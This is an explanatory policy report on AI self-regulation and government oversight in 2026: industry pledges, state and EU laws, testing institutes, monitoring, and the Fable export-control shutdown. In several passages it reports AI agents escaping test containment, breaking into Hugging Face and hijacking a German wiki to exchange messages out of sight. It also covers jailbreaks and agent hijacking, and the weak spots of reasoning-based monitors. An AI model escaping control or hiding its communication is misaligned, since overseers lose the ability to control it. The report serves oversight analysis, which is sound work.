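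According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the publisher has also long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several panel members share its concerns. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the publisher's questionnaire, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can reasonably reject such a ban and still test its models well.

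Mistral objected that the index penalises developers who let customers download their models and add their own controls. This may explain some of Mistral's low marks, but the company had also published no safety framework, which it could have done without restricting its models.

For these reasons, the exact grades deserve less weight than the findings anyone can check. For example, a reader can compare two versions of a framework and see that a promise to pause is gone, regardless of the reviewers' views on AI.

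### Rivals, customers and the press

Journalists have noticed several breaches, but usually late, through leaked emails or the company's own announcement. Customers notice faults in the products they use but see little of a company's internal tests. Rivals understand the technology best. They can copy a competitor's good practices, but they can also use its retreat as an excuse for their own, as Williams and Freund fear they will after Anthropic's change.

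These groups can cite the ratings. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the index was influencing discussions inside the companies, and that few had wanted to take part at first. He has an interest in saying so because his institute publishes the index, but the answers from five companies give his account some support. xAI, which had taken part in earlier editions, did not answer the questionnaire this time, and the institute could only lower its score.

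### What self-regulation has achieved

Self-regulation has also produced new safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic began using filters it had developed to meet its own framework. They block requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Some other companies have since introduced similar filters against biological weapons. An official who had never worked on such a model would have struggled to specify these filters in advance, and a developer can adjust them as soon as users find a way around them.

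Companies can also move faster than legislatures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly like Anthropic's within months of its first version. Two years after that version appeared, California passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to have such a framework. The US Congress remains deadlocked over a federal law. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in technology had made the proposals in an earlier House task force report obsolete. A company that works in many countries can also apply one voluntary practice in all of them, even where the laws differ.

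The companies' voluntary frameworks gave lawmakers a model. Anthropic says the principles behind its policy and similar ones helped inform the California law, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, all of which call for frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund, who do not work for the company, also describe the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for these rules. Without them, legislators would have had to invent a procedure for a technology few of them knew well.

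Laws have influenced the companies in turn. The Future of Life Institute observed that five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. OpenAI has issued a separate document explaining how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements, and keeps its voluntary framework for practices that go beyond them. This division of work is sensible because companies can try out new safeguards and a government can make the successful ones compulsory, so that a developer can no longer drop them when a rival does.

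### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The US government has so far chosen to rely mainly on AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four commitments, which are layers of control within and around each company. The companies set dates for them at a meeting with the administration on 3 December.

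| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do, whether they behave as intended, and whether they break into other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
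| An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The dates make this accord easier to check than the commitments of 2023. The White House will know by January whether each company has hired an auditor, and so will the public if the company names the firm. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also say only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the last deadline, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

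It is harder to find out whether the controls work. The people best placed to notice a failure are the internal team, the auditor and the board committee. All of them belong to the company or work for it, so how it chooses and pays its auditor matters a good deal. Under the four commitments, as Mascellino lists them, the auditor reports its findings to the board, and the company does not have to publish them.

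The accord contains no penalties and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball notes that Trump left the Federal Trade Commission off his list of agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might have been able to treat a false claim about safety controls as a breach of existing law.

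Opinions of the accord differ. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm to the public. The accord's signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, which leaves room for Pascal's view.

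### What chemical plants and nuclear reactors suggest

Two older industries tried to regulate themselves after disasters, with very different results. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The industry responded with the Responsible Care programme, which the main US trade association adopted in the late 1980s. Members had to accept codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. In the early years they assessed their own progress, and the association did not publish individual companies' results.

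King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the programme's members with other US chemical companies, using the toxic emissions figures that factories must report to the government. They found no evidence that the programme had made its members improve faster, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, since a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work it requires.

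Their study measured emissions, so it does not show whether Responsible Care prevented accidents. Companies that chose to join may also have differed from the rest in other ways. But the study had an advantage over most research on AI companies. Because the law required every large factory to report its emissions, King and Lenox could compare what members and non-members did without relying on what either group said about its commitment to safety.

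The nuclear industry built a stricter system. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how teams that included engineers from other companies inspected and graded each plant. The chief executives then learned one another's grades at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant had to face colleagues who understood what the grade meant. They had reason to care about one another's plants, because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them.

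INPO also had a regulator behind it. Its repeated criticism of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in the 1980s had little effect until 1987, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a harsh assessment of the company's management, and its top executives soon left.

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, was weaker than the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because a member company could perform badly without outsiders finding out, and would lose nothing if they did. INPO's inspectors visited plants, rival companies knew the results, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut a plant down.

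The Joint Commitment falls between the two. It provides for outside auditors, which the early Responsible Care programme lacked, but each company hires its own, and nothing in the four commitments lets the other signatories see the results. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could also send one team of inspectors to all six. The US government has some power to intervene. In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department used export controls to have an Anthropic model suspended. But the Joint Commitment does not say that a failed audit would lead to such an order.

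Even so, AI companies could not simply copy INPO. Most US electricity companies in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so they could show their weaknesses to an engineer from another company without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and an inspector from one could learn valuable secrets at the other. INPO also covered every company that ran a nuclear power plant in the United States, while developers such as Mistral and DeepSeek have not signed the accord.

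INPO's success also came with secrecy. Operators spoke frankly to its inspectors partly because the institute kept its reports from the public, but this meant people living near a plant could not find out the plant's grade.

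## How governments find out what companies and models are doing

Until recently, governments had no records on AI developers comparable to the emissions figures King and Lenox used to test the chemical industry's promises. Some governments now require developers to file reports, and some can demand documents or test models themselves.

### What companies must report in three US states

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, so only California's law has a record to judge.

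SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new model before releasing it. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and review it every year. The law sets no particular standard for these documents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A developer has to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

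A weak framework can therefore satisfy the law. But once a large developer publishes one, the state can penalise the developer for not following it, which nobody could do under pure self-regulation. The developer can still change the framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Developers give other information to the state in confidence. Brookings, a think tank, explains that they must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, according to the text of the law on CounselStack, a legal database. Large developers also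 send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, either every three months or, according to the office's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies.

New York uses the same revenue threshold but gives its officials somewhat more resources and authority. Large developers must file a statement with the Department of Financial Services that identifies the company and, if it is privately held, its owners. They also pay a share of the department's costs for running this system, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A new office in the department can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so New York can change some details without passing another law. MultiState's *New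 York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

Illinois is the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Particle News reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups objected to its effects on liability and on open-source developers.

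| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
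| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York originally allowed penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but lawmakers cut them to bring the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company that considered only money might prefer a $1 million fine to the $20 million safety check in the earlier example, unless it expected many violations or feared bad publicity.

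The reporting deadlines are also too long for officials to stop a fast incident. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so even a report filed within 72 hours could arrive after it ended. The reports are more useful for warning other companies and improving the rules.

### The first year of "trust but verify"

SB 53 leaves the design of precautions to the companies, but it is also a way to gather evidence. Singer and colleagues expect it to help lawmakers, who still know too little to prescribe particular safeguards, write better laws later. John Bailey defends the same approach in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. His argument is persuasive as long as the important information reaches the state.

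California did not learn of the Hugging Face break-in through its channel for reporting such incidents. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents can therefore break into another company without triggering a report. New York adopted some of California's key definitions, so its shorter reporting deadline may not help in a similar case.

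The duty to follow a published framework has also led to a dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI rejected the claim, arguing that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Enforcing a company's own promises gives it a reason to write them vaguely, and SB 53 does little to prevent this.

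California's officials may have learned a lot from confidential reports, but outsiders cannot easily tell. The office may not release incident reports in response to public records requests, and even the versions it gives to legislators may have passages removed (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without company names. Some secrecy is reasonable because a report may describe a security hole that others could exploit, but it means the public has to trust the office as well as the companies.

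Several parties want a stronger law. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In November, the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Singer and colleagues say that the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and build up its ability to evaluate models. The most obvious fix would be to count a break-in at an outside organisation as a critical incident, even if nobody is hurt.

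### The European Commission's right to look inside

The European Union gives its officials more power to verify what companies tell them. Only the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Developers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

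The office prefers to begin with informal talks. If these do not settle its concerns, it can use powers that Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out in order:

- Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents, such as technical descriptions of a model and reports on its risks.
- If the documents are insufficient, or its scientific panel warns of a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
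- When it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require a remedy under Article 93. This can be a new safeguard or, in an extreme case, the model's withdrawal from the market. A company can also offer commitments of its own, which the Commission can then make legally binding.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that this would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet, which is far larger than a Californian penalty. Under Article 101, a company also risks a fine for withholding documents, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Otherwise, a company with something to hide might find it cheaper to withhold information.

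Many developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Christoph reports that the Commission promises to place more trust in companies that sign and expects to demand information more often from those that don't. Meta has not signed. The arrangement saves officials time, but it relies on companies keeping their promises, and some that signed have broken or weakened promises before.

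The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August. It asked some of the most advanced developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send another demand and then fine it.

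### The case against OpenAI and Anthropic

The agent incidents of 2026 were the first serious test of these powers. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal demands. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, officials wanted to know every instance in which a model had escaped containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Independent scientists on the Commission's panel contributed questions.

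By early December, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, Bloomberg reported. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies to its demands.

The main legal obstacle is Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a paper from the German think tank cep, argues that the break-in falls under this exemption because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. The duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market.

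The exemption may protect OpenAI less than this suggests. The European Digital SME Alliance (2026), which represents small technology companies, points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is on sale in Europe. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. If the companies successfully argue that the exemption applies, the Act will cover models that customers use but not some that developers are still testing, even when a test harms outsiders.

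OpenAI has sent the Commission a report on another incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay. A Commission spokesman would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so the public cannot judge whether OpenAI reported in time. The spokesman said such reports must be precise about the measures a company intends to take.

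The case shows that a legal right to information can matter. Officials asked for documents, judged the ones they received inadequate, and could then demand more. It is not yet clear whether the new answers are complete. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), European civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to check these claims, including test results and the amount of computation used.

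### Testing by invitation in Britain and the United States

Two government bodies have tested frontier models without a general legal right to do so. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, hires its own researchers and tests models for abilities such as hacking and helping to make biological weapons. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the standards agency that measured the accuracy of face recognition. Developers give both bodies access under voluntary agreements, sometimes before a model's release and with some of its safeguards switched off.

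The British institute has tested how well models' safeguards hold. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes a search for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that make a model answer almost any forbidden question. The institute's experts found one in every system they tested, but the time they needed to get around the safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. This result is useful because it measures an improvement that companies might otherwise only assert.

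In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a web browser and other software for its user. OpenAI reported that CAISI's researchers had found two security flaws the company had missed, and had combined them with a method for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time, and could have let an outsider control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

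A voluntary test can lead to a quick fix because testers and engineers work together, and a company has little reason to dispute a fault in its own product. But the company can decide what to share and when. The British institute could not compel developers to give it access to their models, and Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had not done so before release, although they had agreed to such tests a few months earlier.

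CAISI does not need permission to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of such models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the comparison. An agency comparing its own country's companies with a foreign rival may have political reasons to publish the result, so it helps that other researchers can download the same model and repeat the tests.

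The two institutes have skilled testers but depend on companies inviting them. The AI Office can demand access but has fewer experienced testers. With OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission says it has so far only requested information.

### China's filing of public AI services

China checks many AI services before the public can use them. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services.

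The company first tests itself. A technical standard of February 2024, the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, lists 31 risks under five headings. They include discrimination, violations of commercial law and infringement of other people's rights, but the first heading covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The standard gives exact figures for the test:

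- The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- It also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those drawn in a test.
- A further 500 or more questions concern matters that the model should discuss, such as Chinese history and culture. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those drawn.

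The last requirement stops a company from passing with a model that refuses all sensitive questions. Local officials then run their own tests. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they asked models from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance large batches of questions, many about political topics and President Xi Jinping. If a service fails, the company has to change it before launch.

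The procedure gives officials direct experience of the models, which Californian officials don't get from reading company summaries. It also shows how easily a state can use a safety test to control speech. The same method could check whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but the government chooses the questions, and the test leaves Chinese users who want frank political information worse off.

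China's filing system would not have detected the break-ins of 2026 either. It covers the content that services provide to the public, and exempts models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. The European exemption for research leaves a similar gap, although the two systems have very different aims.

### Following agents after release

A log can record each instruction an AI agent receives, each program it runs and each website it visits, along with the times, so investigators can reconstruct an incident step by step.

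Logs help only if companies keep them long enough. Anthropic discovered its earliest break-in from records about three months old, so a developer that deleted its logs after 30 days would probably have missed it. The AI Act requires the makers and users of high-risk systems, such as software that assesses loan applications, to keep automatic logs for at least six months. But the EU has postponed these rules to December 2027, and they do not cover every agent. For now, companies largely decide what to record and how long to keep it.

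Identifiers help outsiders to recognise an agent. The simplest kind is a name that the agent gives to each website it visits, but any program could fake this. A digital signature is more secure. The operator uses a secret key to attach a code to each request. Only that key can produce the code, and the website checks it against a public key that the operator has published. OpenAI uses this method for ChatGPT Agent, so a website can tell a genuine request from an imitation and complain to the right company. Signatures work when the operator cooperates, but an agent that escapes from a test may send requests without one, or use a stolen password and appear to be the password's owner.

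Companies also use software to monitor agents, often by reading the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. This is difficult when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose that agents perform a million tasks a day and break out of their permitted environment in ten. A monitoring tool catches nine of the ten, but also raises a false alarm on one in every thousand harmless tasks. It will raise about 1,009 alarms a day, fewer than 1 per cent of them genuine. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 21 people working eight hours a day to find nine incidents. The staff will get used to false alarms and may dismiss a real one.

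cep quotes an expert who warns that nobody has yet solved this problem for monitoring based on a model's reasoning. The difficulty may also be growing. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Officials who receive only a company's confirmed incidents will not see the alarms that its staff dismissed, so they should ask for these as well.

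### Records of computing power

An authority can use hardware records to check part of what a developer declares. The computation in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and the length of the run in seconds.

A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a training run on 10,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. It passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 29 days and California's threshold of 10²⁶ after about 290 days. A developer with 100,000 chips could reach California's threshold in a month.

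Suppose a developer declares that a model stayed just below the European threshold, but its rental bills show that it used 10,000 chips for 60 days. At the same efficiency, those chips would have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold. Officials could then ask the developer to explain the difference, which might have a good explanation, such as failed runs or other work on the same chips.

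The AI Act already requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The checks on computing power that the open letter demands would let officials find developers that don't notify the Commission. But a company can divide the work among data centres in several countries, where the Commission may have no right to see the computing bills.

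### The people who have to read it all

Governments need staff who can understand all of this material. The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). These 72 people do most of the work on general-purpose models.

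As the new powers were about to take effect, the Commission had proposed 38 more posts for the office, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget, as Soares explains. Fortune (2026) reported them as an expansion already under way. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reports that the Commission expects about 40 further positions in the two teams during 2027. If it fills them all, the teams will have about 110 people. Christoph cites a report by the civil society group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 in the two teams, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

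The companies have far more staff than the AI Office. The frontier AI company employees who signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* alone number 1,324, about nine times the Office's staff. Most of the signatories do not work on safety or deal with regulators, so the figure exaggerates the difference in any single investigation. But a company can move its best engineers onto a dispute with the Commission within a day, and it can pay them much more than an official earns.

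Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for break-ins. If officials spent five minutes on each, they would need about 11,750 hours, or roughly a month's work for all 72 people in the two teams. In practice, they would use software to search the logs and read only the suspicious cases themselves, but they would still have to understand the software well enough to know what it might miss.

The shortage is partly due to money. Transformer compared the AI Office's €46.5 million with the £100 million that Britain's institute received at its start, and found that at least two officials left the AI Office for the institute in 2025. The AI Office can call on its panel of 60 independent experts, but they have other jobs.

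National authorities are responsible for most other AI systems, including many that decide about loans or jobs. Every EU country should have named a contact point by August 2025, but by March 2026 the Commission's list showed contact points for only eight of the 27, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). A citizen in one of the other countries might not have known which office to write to.

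### Whether officials can keep up

Critics of a larger state role argue that officials will always lag behind companies. By the time officials understand one model, the company has released another, and people who can evaluate a frontier model usually earn more by helping to build one. Officials may therefore approve a company's paperwork without understanding it, and the public may then feel safer than it should.

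The events of 2026 support part of this argument. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own test. OpenAI needed days to recognise its own agents, so an EU or Californian official would probably not have noticed sooner. But the delay also shows that employing the best engineers is not enough. An outside authority that received reports from both companies could have compared them, even if it could not build a model itself.

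Supporters of stronger powers reply that companies control what officials see, and that officials can't learn enough to ask good questions without a legal right of access. The European Digital SME Alliance complains that almost everything the public knows about the Hugging Face incident came from the company that caused it.

The British institute became one of the more capable testers in the world without the power to compel anybody. It did so by paying for skilled staff and offering companies a competent outside test, which they wanted. But its access depended on their goodwill, and companies are likely to cooperate least when a test could delay a valuable product or expose them to a lawsuit. In a mild example of this, OpenAI and Anthropic at first gave the AI Office insufficient documents.

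The disagreement is therefore largely about whether governments should first secure legal access or hire experts. A government with legal access but few experts will collect documents it cannot assess, and even a well-staffed one may miss the most important cases if it lacks that access. Hiring experts takes longer than passing a law, which is a reason to start early. According to Soares, Chloé Touzet of the research group SaferAI advises the AI Office to concentrate in the meantime on the few companies with the most capable models. If the office divided its 38 safety staff among six developers, about six officials could follow each company and build up knowledge of its tests and incidents from one model to the next.

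## The power to stop a model: the American case of 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model off the market. It used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, against two Anthropic models that were three days old. It had no law made for that purpose and no published standard. Ten days before it acted, President Trump had signed an order that invited developers to cooperate voluntarily and disclaimed any intention of licensing them. The case shows how much officials can do with discretion, the freedom to use their own judgement where no fixed rule settles the matter.

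### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals mainly with computer security. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected partners. In the order, Trump told his agencies to prepare for more models like it and gave them 60 days to set up two procedures.

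One is a classified process for testing a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, uses it to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The other is a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners.

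Under section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorising a compulsory licence. But the order leaves agencies' powers under other laws intact and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. An agency that already had the power to stop a model could still use it, and the developer could not sue on the basis of section 3(c).

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if big developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the dangers. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could attract attackers.

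### Nineteen days in June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of partners could use it, to find and fix weaknesses in software. Anthropic had told the government several times about the Fable release and met no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

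On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, told senior officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak that got around Fable's safeguards. Officials spent hours on Friday urging Anthropic to withdraw the model. By Anthropic's account, they gave it 90 minutes to do so at 1 p.m. At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m.

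Officials seem to have wanted this result. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised the letter meant taking the models offline, he called the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who told him that was the goal.

Anthropic then sent engineers to Washington. A US official told Axios that the NSA and CAISI, the government's testing centre, found the company's first changes inadequate and asked for more. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

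Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and that this classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official research.

### The dispute over the danger

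David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the model or withdraw it, and that Amodei had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Another official told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway (*They screwed us*, 2026).

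The government may have had another reason to act. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China of having already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that the White House had never raised this with the company.

Anthropic did not dispute that Amazon had found something, but argued that the finding was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable had also written code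 showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. The company wrote that if such a finding were enough for a recall, no frontier developer could release anything new.

Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but it named the models, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The government has not published its own finding. On the public evidence, Amazon's report was a good reason to demand a repair but only weak grounds for a recall.

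The government's position was stronger in two respects. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, so officials had reason to worry about more than the one example in front of them. The company had also said publicly for months how dangerous Mythos was. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that "if you describe your product as a munition", a government will eventually believe it (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

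### An export rule applied to a chatbot

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told Congress in July that such letters need no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

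It is uncertain whether the law allows this. The essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review notes that the regulation the department cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, while the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. American law treats handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But a Fable user receives only answers. The model's weights stay on Anthropic's computers, and the bureau has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best reply is that a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers.

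Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered the legal basis plausible on its face but criticised the letter for having no standards. He also observed that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because its members thought existing law did not cover such access.

### What users lost

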